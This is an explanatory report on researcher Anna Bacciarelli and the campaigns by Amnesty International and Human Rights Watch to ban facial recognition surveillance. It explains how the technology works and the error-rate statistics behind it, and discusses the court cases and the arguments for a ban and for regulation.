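# Anna Bacciarelli's advocacy for bans on facial recognition and biometric surveillance

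## Who is Anna Bacciarelli, and what is facial recognition surveillance?

Anna Bacciarelli is a London-based researcher on technology and human rights. She started Amnesty International's research programme on artificial intelligence in 2016 and is now the senior AI researcher at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses and lobbies governments to end them. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numerical data and compares it with stored faces. Bacciarelli has argued that governments should outlaw its use for surveillance. She said in September 2023 that human rights experts around the world agree that "the only solution is to urgently ban" it. Her statement appears in *180+ tech experts call for global stop to facial recognition surveillance* (2023), a press release from the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Amnesty has called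 for a ban since June 2020, and Human Rights Watch has joined several such calls.

Bacciarelli came to the subject after about a decade of running digital projects and public campaigns for British charities, including Amnesty UK and the mental health charity Mind. Her current staff profile, Human Rights Watch's *Anna Bacciarelli*, describes her as Amnesty's first researcher on AI and algorithmic accountability, the question of who answers for decisions that software makes or shapes. Her best-documented work there is the Toronto Declaration of May 2018, a statement on equality and discrimination in machine learning. The Toronto Declaration's *Authors* lists her and Joe Westby of Amnesty as lead drafters, along with three people from the digital rights group Access Now. In a statement Access Now published at the launch, she praised the declaration for setting "tangible and actionable standards"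 for states and companies under binding human rights law.

After leaving Amnesty, she managed grants on AI at the Open Society Foundations, and in 2022 she moved to Human Rights Watch. She also runs REAL ML, a network for people who study the harms of algorithms. Code for Science and Society, the non-profit that took REAL ML on as a partner, says that she leads it with Vidushi Marda and that it held its first workshop in 2019.

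The one report on her Human Rights Watch profile is about platform work in the United States, not facial recognition. Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025) announced it as a 155-page study of seven companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex, which the organization accuses of misclassifying workers as independent contractors. The opening of the report itself, Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), lists faces among the things that employers scan to monitor performance, but the report's subject is pay and labour rights.

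No known source gives the date she left Amnesty. She was still speaking as its technology and human rights adviser in September 2019. By January 2021, Matt Mahmoudi was speaking as its researcher on AI and human rights. Amnesty first called for a ban between those dates, so it is uncertain whether she was still on the staff then.

### Which words are hers

Very little of what Amnesty and Human Rights Watch have published on facial recognition carries her name. The main evidence for her influence is an earlier version of her Human Rights Watch profile, also titled *Anna Bacciarelli*, which said that she led Amnesty's research, policy development and advocacy on algorithms and biometrics, including "evidence and analysis that led to the organisation calling for a ban". This is an employer's account of its own staff member, perhaps written with her help, and it concerns the groundwork for the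 decision. The call itself (Amnesty International, 2020) is unsigned. It seems fair to count her among the people behind Amnesty's position, but not to attribute the wording of the call to her.

The campaigning that came next seems to have been more Mahmoudi's work than Bacciarelli's. Amnesty's release launching its Ban the Scan campaign, which the New Zealand news site Scoop carried as *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, quoted him and not her. His publisher, Haymarket Books, wrote in an undated author biography, *Matt Mahmoudi*, that he had spent two years leading Amnesty's effort to ban the technology.

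Bacciarelli very probably wrote Human Rights Watch's *Time to Ban Facial Recognition from Public Spaces and Borders* (2023), a short article published on 29 September 2023. An older copy of her Human Rights Watch profile, also titled *Anna Bacciarelli*, lists an article by her with that date, and three days earlier she had been the organisation's spokesperson on the same subject. A newsletter that Human Rights Watch (2023) sent out on 3 October repeats much of the article, in places almost word for word, but doesn't mention her, so its wording cannot safely be attributed to her.

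Coalition texts are even harder to attribute to her. Six organisations, including Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, drafted the open letter that Amnesty International (2021) published in June 2021, but they named no individual drafters. Human Rights Watch had not yet hired her, so she cannot have done its share of the drafting.

This report treats a statement as hers only where it appears in quotation marks next to her name. It treats the September 2023 article as probably hers, and attributes everything else to the organisation or coalition that issued it. That leaves two short quotations on facial recognition, from 2019 and 2023. A third quotation, on another subject, is consistent with them. When Google dropped some of its self-imposed limits on AI in February 2025, she told the BBC that the decision showed why voluntary principles are "not an adequate substitute" for regulation (*Concern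 over Google ending ban on AI weapons*). The 2023 article expresses the same distrust of company promises.

### How the software finds a face

*In Focus Facial Recognition Tech Stories* (2021) describes the usual process. Software finds one or more faces in a camera image, identifies the features that distinguish each face, and compares them with a database or a watchlist (the faces the operator wants to find). Nobody asks the person in the picture for consent.

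Before British police use facial recognition on a street, they put together a watchlist. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government factsheet, it may include wanted people and suspects, but also missing or vulnerable people and people who pose a risk to themselves or others. The software converts each watchlist photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. When somebody walks past the camera, the software finds their face in the video and makes a template of it. It then compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.

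Two pictures of the same person almost never produce identical numbers, because light, angle and age all change the image. The software therefore cannot look for an exact match, so the operator has to set a threshold score at or above which the system treats two faces as the same. The system compares the passer-by's template with every template on the watchlist and issues an alert if any score reaches the threshold. If none does, British police systems delete the passer-by's data immediately. If there is an alert, a nearby officer receives it and decides what to do, but needs reasonable grounds of their own before making an arrest. Police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

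Someone has to choose the threshold, and no setting avoids both kinds of mistake. Lowering it catches more people on the watchlist but also leads to more stops of strangers who resemble them, while raising it has the opposite effect. The example below uses invented numbers for a camera that 10,000 people pass, 20 of whom are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
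|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 19 | 1 | 100 | 84% |
| 0.70 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.80 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8% |

A false alert is a reported match to the wrong person. False alerts can legitimately be counted as a share of bystanders or as a share of all alerts. At the lowest threshold in the table, the system wrongly flags about 1% of bystanders, yet 84% of its alerts are wrong. Both figures describe the same afternoon. Nearly everyone who passes a street camera is not on the list, so even a small error rate among bystanders can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. A police force will tend to quote the first figure and a campaign group the second, and a reader who doesn't know that the figures measure different things may think one side is lying.

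A longer watchlist also raises the risk of a false alert, because each added face is another that an innocent passer-by might resemble. According to the British factsheet, that risk is at most 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 images at the settings police use. If each comparison had the same independent chance *p* of a false match, a passer-by's risk with a watchlist of *n* images would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *np* when *p* is tiny. That makes *p* about 1 in 60 million, and a watchlist ten times as long would raise the risk to roughly 1 in 600. Real faces are not independent in this way (siblings look alike, for example), but the risk still rises with the length of the watchlist.

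### One face or many, now or later

Much of the argument over a ban depends on the difference between verification and identification, both of which compare face templates. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they say they are, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that searches a database or watchlist for a person's face. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), published by the network of campaign groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), sets out the difference. In verification, the person presents their own face and, in effect, their own stored template, which can stay on the phone or in the passport chip. In identification, somebody else usually holds the templates, and the person only has to be there. EDRi also warns that some vendors describe identification software as verification, apparently because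 verification sounds less risky.

EU law also uses the term remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from bodily features, usually without their taking part. EDRi's test is whether the system can scan people who have not presented themselves to it and may not know about it, rather than how many metres away they are. In EDRi's airport example, a traveller who enrols at home and then shows their face at a kiosk is not undergoing remote identification, because the kiosk scans only that traveller. If the airport instead uses ceiling cameras to pick out anyone who did not enrol, the system has to scan everybody in the hall. EDRi prefers to call remote identification many-to-many because the system has to scan the whole crowd even if police are looking for only one person.

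Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Retrospective facial recognition searches recorded images for a match after the event. British police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, using pictures from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. A trained operator checks each possible match before an investigating officer sees it. Officers in South Wales and Gwent also use a phone app to photograph someone in front of them and look up who it is.

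EDRi argues that retrospective searches are no milder than live ones, even though they normally start from a particular crime. It says recorded footage lets the authorities work out where a person went and whom they met over months or years, which could expose a journalist's sources more thoroughly than any live camera. That is a fair point about what stored footage makes possible, but it applies less well to a single search for a burglar, and EDRi doesn't really separate the two.

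### What the campaigns want to stop

The campaigners object to some uses of facial recognition, but not all. In 2020, Amnesty International defined the technology to include verification, but called for a ban only on mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. The 2021 coalition focused on identification in publicly accessible spaces and extended the demand to private companies, covering shops, stadiums, schools and workplaces. It made no exception for retrospective searches and wanted courts to reject facial recognition matches as evidence in criminal cases. The September 2023 joint statement, epicenter.works' *Global statement*, again addressed both the state and private companies, and added the surveillance of people in migration and asylum contexts.

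All these texts focus on public space, largely because of what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity, such as joining a protest, because they fear being watched. The legal test the campaigners invoke most often is proportionality, which requires that an interference with a right be no greater than its aim justifies. Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance always fails this test.

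"Ban" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means a prohibition that no safeguard or improvement in accuracy would lift, whereas a moratorium can end once stated conditions are met. Both stop the technology's use at first, and their supporters often sign the same statements. In September 2019 the Conservative MP David Davis wanted live facial recognition halted so that Parliament could debate it and write proper rules, which is a moratorium. Big Brother Watch's *MPs and rights groups call for “urgent stop” to facial recognition surveillance* (2019) quotes both Davis and Bacciarelli, who said that the systems had no place in public spaces "until the human rights risks are addressed". Her 2023 statement no longer includes that condition.

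None of these demands is aimed mainly at phone unlocking, although the 2021 coalition worried that verification schemes could leave behind large central databases for others to reuse. The police phone app is harder to classify because it identifies people in the street but scans only one person standing in front of an officer. That is not remote under EDRi's definition, and it is hardly the scanning of people "en masse" that Human Rights Watch objected to in 2023. EDRi still considers it a danger because officers choose whom to stop and may choose by race.

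## What did she and her organisations call for, and how did the demand change?

In 2018 Bacciarelli was asking states and companies to apply existing equality law to machine learning in general, and by 2023 she was asking governments to outlaw one use of it. Amnesty made the decisive change between January and June 2020, apparently without saying publicly that its position had changed.

### Standards first, then a halt

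Bacciarelli and the four other lead drafters wrote the original text of the Toronto Declaration. On 15 May 2018 they took it to the Toronto offices of the company Element AI, where more than 30 people discussed it and edited parts of it. The declaration's list of participants includes a privacy manager from Facebook, a senior vice-president of Element AI, and Cynthia Wong of Human Rights Watch. Amnesty and Access Now launched the declaration on 16 May, and Human Rights Watch endorsed it immediately.

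Access Now (2018) presented the declaration as an account of what human rights law already required. States had obligations, companies had responsibilities, and people harmed by a system should have a remedy. Access Now named policing, immigration and asylum among the fields where it saw a risk of discrimination, but its announcement did not mention facial recognition or propose any prohibition. This approach assumes that governments and companies will keep using such systems, and aims to hold them accountable for the results.

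Sixteen months later Bacciarelli backed a much more specific demand. In a joint call published by Big Brother Watch on 18 September 2019, MPs from several parties and 25 campaign and technology groups urged British police and private companies to immediately stop using live facial recognition in public spaces. It had just emerged that cameras were scanning faces on the King's Cross estate in London, in a Sheffield shopping centre and in a Liverpool museum. Speaking for Amnesty, Bacciarelli objected that this was happening "without adequate oversight and accountability". She wanted a public debate about how and why people were using the technology, and who stood to benefit.

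A government could meet those requests, at least in principle, because Parliament can hold a debate and set up a regulator. She therefore seems to have been supporting a moratorium when she said the systems had no place in public until the human rights risks had been addressed, although someone who thought the risks could never be addressed might have said the same.

Amnesty set similar conditions elsewhere that winter. When London's Metropolitan Police announced in January 2020 that it would soon start using the cameras, Allan Hogarth of Amnesty International UK said that the force must put them "on hold until these significant concerns are addressed". In Moscow, the activist Alyona Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov were asking a court to prohibit facial recognition at rallies and order the deletion of data already stored. As the hearing opened on 31 January, Amnesty International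 supported their concerns and said there could be no place for the technology in law enforcement until states and companies could demonstrate that their use of it complied with international human rights law. This was stricter than the British wording because it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use the technology, though it still allowed them to use it if they met that burden.

### Amnesty drops the condition

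On 11 June 2020 Amnesty International called for a ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other state agencies, and set no condition for lifting it. The ban on use would apply to governments. The other four bans would apply to the companies that supply them, which could no longer build such systems for police at home or export them to police abroad. The demand did not cover shops, landlords or other private users, so in that respect it was narrower than the British call Bacciarelli had backed nine months earlier.

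Amnesty International had already made much of this criticism in January. In the Moscow statement, its Russia director, Natalia Zviagina, objected to the bulk collection of sensitive data "without individualized reasonable suspicion", a phrase Amnesty used again in June. In June it also classed such collection as indiscriminate mass surveillance, which it regards as disproportionate in every case. If both claims are accepted, no police force could ever satisfy the condition, so there is no reason to keep it.

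It is less clear why Amnesty took the extra step at that moment. The immediate occasion was the protests after the killing of George Floyd. Michael Kleinman said in the American section's release, *As global protests continue, facial recognition technology must be banned*, that police departments across the United States were using the technology to identify protesters. In that release Amnesty called for a ban on use by agencies in the United States and on exports from the country, while its main statement had no geographical limit. Amnesty also pointed to American cities that had already passed restrictions. It did not mention in either text the conditional position it had held in January or explain what had happened since.

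The protests may have changed minds inside the organisation, or they may have been a good moment to announce a position its researchers had already been working towards. The older Human Rights Watch profile fits the second explanation slightly better, because it credits Bacciarelli with evidence and analysis that led to the call, but a staff biography isn't enough to show which is right.

### Ban the Scan

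Amnesty turned the demand into a public campaign, Ban the Scan, on 26 January 2021 (date inferred from The Next Web's *Amnesty International calls for ban on facial recognition*, 2021). The campaign started in New York City, where Amnesty wanted legislation to stop the police using facial recognition for mass surveillance. Its partners included the New York Civil Liberties Union, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, AI for the People, the office of the city's Public Advocate and the state senator Brad Hoylman.

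The main case in the launch release published by Amnesty International's Canadian section was that of Derrick Ingram, a co-founder of the social justice group Warriors in the Garden. New York police accused him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone at a protest in June 2020. On 7 August dozens of officers tried to force their way into his apartment. A camera caught one of them outside holding a document titled "Facial Identification Section Informational Lead Report", which matched his face to a photograph from Instagram. The police left only after he streamed the events live and a crowd gathered.

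The case is strong evidence that police used facial recognition against a protest organiser. But it looks like a retrospective search for one suspect, and Amnesty's demand concerned "mass surveillance", which most readers would probably take to mean scanning crowds. Amnesty later removed this mismatch with a broad definition, writing in *Inside the NYPD’s Surveillance Machine* that "Facial recognition for identification is mass surveillance". Under that definition, the ban covers every one-to-many search, including a search for a burglar caught on a shop camera. That is a much bigger demand than the phrase "mass surveillance" suggests, and someone who signed the petition with street cameras in mind might not have noticed.

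The campaign's website helped residents to comment on the police department's use of the technology under a city law on surveillance oversight. Amnesty also planned a tool to help residents file freedom of information requests and find out where the police used facial recognition in their neighbourhoods. Amnesty's own request, filed with others, failed because the department refused to provide the information.

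Meanwhile, more than 7,000 volunteers mapped cameras at New York City's intersections using Google Street View images supplied by Amnesty International. Three people checked each intersection, and the volunteers found over 25,500 public and private cameras. Amnesty's analysts then compared the results with police stop records and census data. People in areas with more stop-and-frisk searches (police stops of pedestrians, sometimes with a search for weapons) were likely to be more exposed to the cameras. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of cameras suitable for facial recognition rose with the share of non-white residents. Police cameras also covered almost all of a sample walk between a subway station and the 2020 protests in Washington Square Park.

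These figures describe cameras whose images police could run through facial recognition software. They don't show where police did so, which is closer to what the information request was meant to uncover. The coverage figures for the protest routes also depend on the assumption that the cameras record at 4K resolution and can therefore pick out a face up to about 120 metres away. So the map is decent evidence that exposure to cameras is unequal, but only indirect evidence that police use facial recognition unequally.

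Amnesty International took the campaign to Hyderabad in November 2021, working with the Internet Freedom Foundation and Article 19. In May 2023 it published research on Hebron and East Jerusalem. Democracy Now! reported that Amnesty described a program called Red Wolf, which scans Palestinians' faces at military checkpoints in Hebron. Amnesty has since added Buenos Aires to the campaign.

No known source shows that Bacciarelli helped run any part of the campaign. Her connection to it is the June 2020 demand, which the campaign adopted.

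### Companies, borders and asylum

The launch release described how tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a mostly Black and Brown housing complex in Brooklyn, had stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition in 2019. Amnesty was then asking for a ban on government use only, which would not have helped them. It widened its demand during 2021, and by November, in Amnesty International's *India* (2021), it was calling for the ban to cover the private sector as well as the state.

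The open letter of June 2021 had already gone that far. Its drafters, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch among them, said they had designed it to help other groups move from a moratorium to a ban. They also gave the kind of reason that was missing in 2020. In the version Amnesty International published, they argued that a moratorium would allow time for evidence and debate, but that the evidence would only confirm what they already knew. The demand covered recognition by gait and voice as well as by face, and "discriminatory targeted surveillance" as well as mass surveillance. They wanted companies to delete the biometric data they had acquired illegitimately, workers to organise against developing and selling such systems, and investors to check what they were funding.

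Bacciarelli made her next known statement on facial recognition in September 2023, supporting a joint statement that EDRi and Big Brother Watch had coordinated. About 120 organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty's British section, and 60 individual experts signed the joint statement. Bacciarelli did not sign it as an individual.

The signatories of the joint statement called on police, other authorities and private companies to "immediately stop" using facial recognition to watch public spaces, which is almost exactly what the British groups had asked for in 2019. The full text, published by Statewatch, one of the signatories, does not contain the word "ban". The signatories kept all four of the earlier concerns (human rights, discrimination, the lack of evidence and the lack of a democratic mandate) and added others, such as missing safeguards and an insufficient legal basis.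 A parliament could supply both of these, so an organisation that wanted only a moratorium could have signed without contradicting its own position. That may be why the wording is so loose.

In the Big Brother Watch release, Bacciarelli claimed that experts agreed on a ban. This went further than the joint statement she was supporting, which is weak evidence for her claim because its signatories had agreed only on a halt and a list of possible reasons for one. The 2021 letter is better evidence, because more than 170 organisations signed its explicit call for a permanent ban. But neither list of signatories shows what experts who did not sign thought.

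The article that Human Rights Watch published three days later, probably written by Bacciarelli, also goes beyond the joint statement. In it, Human Rights Watch uses the word "ban" and says the technology has "no safe use-case" on the streets or at borders. The signatories had wanted companies to stop using facial recognition for surveillance, while Human Rights Watch wanted them to stop creating it for that purpose as well.

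The 2021 letter had already listed border control agencies among the bodies to be bound, but only for surveillance in publicly accessible places. The 2023 signatories objected to the surveillance of people "in migration or asylum contexts" wherever it happened, which would presumably include a closed reception centre. Amnesty International had been making a related point since June. In *EU* (2023), it welcomed a European Parliament vote for a ban on facial recognition but warned that the vote left migrants, refugees and asylum seekers at risk. Passport gates that carry out only verification probably fall outside all these demands, though neither the signatories nor Human Rights Watch said so explicitly.

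The demand on companies came up again in February 2025, when Google rewrote its AI principles, though most of the argument was about weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), the old principles had ruled out AI for weapons and AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. Bacciarelli told the BBC that an industry leader abandoning "red lines it set for itself" was a worrying sign.

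### Smaller requests since 2024

Human Rights Watch asked for less in the later coalition texts it signed. On 15 October 2024 it joined Amnesty, Access Now and seven other organisations in commenting on draft export rules from the US Department of Commerce. The department had proposed an export control on facial recognition used in mass surveillance and crowd scanning, which would make companies apply for a licence before selling it to certain buyers. The groups applauded the proposal and asked officials to add all remote biometric identification to the control list, including systems that recognise people by their eyes, gait or voice (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

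They also wanted the department to apply its planned controls on foreign police and security services to more countries. They gave the example of Kyrgyzstan, where a police command centre was expanding its use of facial recognition and the government had agreed to share data with Russia that could help identify men who had escaped military service. The draft control would not have covered Kyrgyzstan. The groups also asked for figures on export licences to be published more often.

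A licensing system is weaker than a ban because it leaves some sales legal. In 2021 both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had wanted companies to stop selling the technology for mass surveillance altogether. The difference doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their minds, since officials had asked for views on a particular draft and could not have used a demand for worldwide prohibition. But the comments do show that both organisations will support partial controls when a ban is not on offer.

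The request that Human Rights Watch signed in August 2025 was smaller still, covering one police force at one event. Eleven groups asked the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, to reverse his decision to use live facial recognition at that year's Notting Hill Carnival, a London street festival celebrating the city's African-Caribbean community. Big Brother Watch (2025) quoted their complaint that the technology "treats all Carnival-goers as potential suspects". According to Statewatch's *UK* (2025), which reproduces part of a Guardian report, they also objected that it was racially biased and that a legal challenge was pending.

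There is no evidence that Bacciarelli drafted either text. Her current Human Rights Watch profile says she leads the organisation's research on AI across all sectors, and no longer mentions facial recognition.

Amnesty was still calling for a ban in late 2025. Biometric Update's *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement* reported that it had made this demand in letters to the Scottish justice secretary, the national police force and its oversight body. Some of the groups that signed the 2023 statement have since made a different demand. In June 2026, as the British government prepared a law on police facial recognition, Big Brother Watch, Liberty, the Open Rights Group and nine others published the minimum protections they wanted it to contain. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reported that these protections would let police use live facial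 recognition where there was a threat to life, to find people suspected of serious crimes, and to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, normally with approval from a judge or an independent authority. Computer Weekly did not name Amnesty or Human Rights Watch among the signatories.

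## Why ban the technology instead of regulating it?

Bacciarelli's two published remarks on facial recognition state a position without arguing for it at length. The reasoning comes from her employers, and Amnesty International gave a full version of it in June 2020. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Police who scan every face in a public place, without suspecting anyone in particular, are carrying out indiscriminate mass surveillance, and that is never a proportionate interference with rights.
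2. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, and even an accurate system falls hardest on people who are already over-policed.
3. It deters people from joining lawful protests.
4. Better software and stricter rules would not remove these harms.

Amnesty concludes that governments should ban the technology. Someone who prefers regulation can accept much of what Amnesty believes about discrimination and protest, but disagree about whether rules could remove the harms and whether Amnesty is right to say "never" in its claim about mass surveillance. If Amnesty is right about "never", it hardly needs its other premises to support a ban.

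### Scanning without suspicion

British judges considered proportionality in a case brought by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition about 50 times and had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. Bridges was near the cameras twice, in a city-centre street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018, and was not on the watchlist either time. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds, according to the press summary of its ruling, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

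One of those grounds was legality. The European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law", which means published rules must stop officials from acting arbitrarily. South Wales Police had no clear rules on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The judges also faulted the force's data protection assessment and its failure to investigate possible bias.

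Bridges lost on proportionality. The police had used the cameras openly and briefly to look for particular people. They made two arrests on the first occasion, and on the second they identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The judges weighed this against the effect on Bridges, whose data the software had discarded almost at once. His lawyers wanted the court to count the effect on everyone else who had walked past too. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal replied that a very slight impact doesn't become weightier because other people share it.

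The ruling contradicts Amnesty's "never", but it is narrow. The judges had already found the police's use unlawful, so they did not need to decide the point. They were considering two deployments and one man's complaint, and they accepted that a court reviewing a general policy might have to weigh the effect on everyone. Their reasoning is also open to challenge, because they weighed the benefits to the public as a whole against the harm to one person at a time. Campaigners fear losing the ability to move around a city unidentified, and it may be wrong to treat that as 500,000 separate, negligible losses.

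The scale has also changed since South Wales Police used watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Between September 2024 and May 2025, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments, using watchlists that averaged 15,537 people. Those figures come from a later High Court case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). A court might weigh proportionality differently at that scale, but these judges did not have to, because the claimants, Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued only that the Met's 2024 policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. The claimants lost, and Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of their case left significant questions unanswered.

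The European Court of Human Rights considered a much harsher use of facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, worked out who he was, and arrested him a week later at an underground station. He said they told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

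In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The court described facial recognition as highly intrusive and held that using it against him met no "pressing social need". But it also held that a state using the technology would need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that the need for safeguards is even greater when the system is live. Cocito (2024), in the paper *Glukhin v. Russia*, therefore reads the ruling to mean that the technology is intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

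Both courts support stricter law, but not a ban on the technology. *Glukhin* comes close to prohibiting one use, identifying peaceful protesters for minor offences. Amnesty's view that scanning a crowd is always disproportionate is its own reading of human rights law. The Court of Appeal rejected that view for two small deployments, and the High Court did not consider it for the much larger operation in London.

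### Who gets misidentified

Amnesty had good evidence in 2020 that the software made more mistakes with some groups. It relied on 2019 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Charles Romine of NIST said these had measured higher rates of false positives, or wrong matches, for women and African Americans, particularly African American women. The tests covered leading systems then in use in the United States, so they are weak evidence about the software a British police force uses now.

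Bridges complained that the police had never properly checked whether the South Wales software was biased, as British equality law requires. He did not allege that it was. The force responded that one of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts, and that 98.5% of the 208 false ones involved white people. The Court of Appeal did not accept this as an answer, because the officer didn't know the ethnicity of everyone who had walked past. If nearly all the passers-by were white, most false alerts would involve white people even if the software were much worse at recognising Black faces. Having an officer review each match before anyone acted on it was not an answer either, since people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

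The Met commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, to test its system, and the laboratory completed its report in March 2023. It ran footage from real deployments through the system. With the threshold at 0.6, the risk of a false match was 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 and about 1 in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on facial recognition, told the High Court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody challenged her account, though Holgate and Farbey noted that neither side had referred them to the text of the report. The result applies only to the thresholds the Met uses, so a force that chose a lower one could not rely on it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the Met's minimum threshold as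 0.6 and its typical one as 0.64.

Live facial recognition now performs far better on the street than it used to. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of about 0.0003%.

The share of alerts that were wrong is higher, because so few passers-by are on the list. The Met's announcement does not give the total number of alerts, but it reports 962 arrests. If nearly all of them began with an alert, no more than about 1% of alerts can have been false. South East Londoner, a local news site, used deployment records to put the figure for 2025 at 0.56%, or about one alert in 180. The court heard of 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, so there were probably around 2,000 alerts in total over that period.

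Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the Met's figures were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met called the sample very small and said any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. Suppose every passer-by was equally likely to set off a false alert. If half of them were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18, which is unusual but not remarkable. If 30% were Black, still well above the Black share of London's population, it would happen about one time in 600.

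The Met's announcement gives no ethnic breakdown of the people it scanned, the same omission that undermined the South Wales officer's figures. The breakdown is hard to produce because the software deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match. A watchlist with many Black faces could also produce this pattern even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, because a Black passer-by would have more potential lookalikes on it. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased, but they are a good reason to keep counting.

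Campaigners have often cited a much worse figure from the Met's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of these trials in 2018 and 2019. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) found that only eight of 42 alerts were verifiably correct. Officers dismissed 16 of the others as not credible, stopped 14 people who turned out not to be the person on the list, and lost four people in the crowd. News reports gave the result as "81% wrong", which is slightly too strong because nobody knows whether those last four were correct matches.

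The 81% is a share of alerts, whereas the Met's 0.0003% is a share of faces, so comparing them greatly exaggerates the improvement. The table uses shares of alerts throughout.

| Police force and period | Alerts | Wrong or unconfirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017–18 | 290 | 208 | 72% |
| Met trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 34 | 81% |
| Met, January to 10 September 2024 | not given | not given | 2.1% |
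| Met, 11 September to December 2024 | 453 | 0 | 0% |
| Met, 2025 | about 2,000 | about 12 | 0.56% |

The improvement is still very large. Part of it probably came from raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, which also makes the system miss more of the people police are looking for. These figures exclude those misses because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert.

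A facial recognition system that rarely makes errors can still harm the people it misidentifies. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The Met later paid him a settlement. It says that none of the ten false alerts in its 2025 figures led to an arrest. It also says that officers spoke to six of the people for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four.

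### When the software is right

Amnesty International also argues that even an accurate system would discriminate. It cites researchers at Georgetown University, who warned in 2016 that Black people were over-represented on American police watchlists. If so, a more accurate system would find more of the people on those lists, and Amnesty fears this would increase surveillance of a community that is already watched too much.

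The placement of cameras raises a similar worry. The Met's policy lets officers use them in "crime hotspots", areas a few hundred metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local police district. Thompson told the High Court that cameras often go to places with larger Black communities. The Met replies that it sends them where crime is highest and that this makes those communities safer. Both could be true, but recorded crime depends partly on where police already patrol, so a rule that looks neutral can repeat old patterns of policing.

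Holgate and Farbey did not settle this. They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful, but found that the claimants' lawyer had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of discrimination.

The argument about unequal policing is serious, but it doesn't obviously lead to a ban on facial recognition in particular. Street patrols, stop-and-search and fingerprint databases also fall hardest on people who are already over-policed, and most people who object to that want police to use them differently. A government could require forces to publish the ethnic make-up of their watchlists and justify each location where they use facial recognition. To support a permanent ban, Amnesty needs its separate claim that scanning crowds is wrong in itself.

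### Staying away from protests

Amnesty argues that facial recognition has a chilling effect on protest. Many people, it says, join a demonstration only because they can be anonymous in the crowd, so a camera that can identify everyone will keep some of them at home.

Official bodies widely accept that this risk is real. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Glukhin* that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have this effect. The judges quoted a 2020 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights found that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear being identified. In its own policy, the Met tells officers to consider whether cameras might deter people from attending a protest or a place of worship.

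These are judgments about what is likely, and none of them measures how many people stay away. The most concrete evidence in the London case came from Carlo, who said she had decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced it would use the cameras there. She said she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. There is no reason to doubt her, but she campaigns against the technology for a living and may not be typical. Surveys of likely protesters, or a comparison of similar events with and without cameras, would be better evidence.

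Fussey and Murray pointed out that police may treat a person who avoids facial recognition cameras as suspicious, even though that person may only be protecting their privacy. Carlo said she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces. The High Court refused to admit that statement because the case was not about how police applied the policy.

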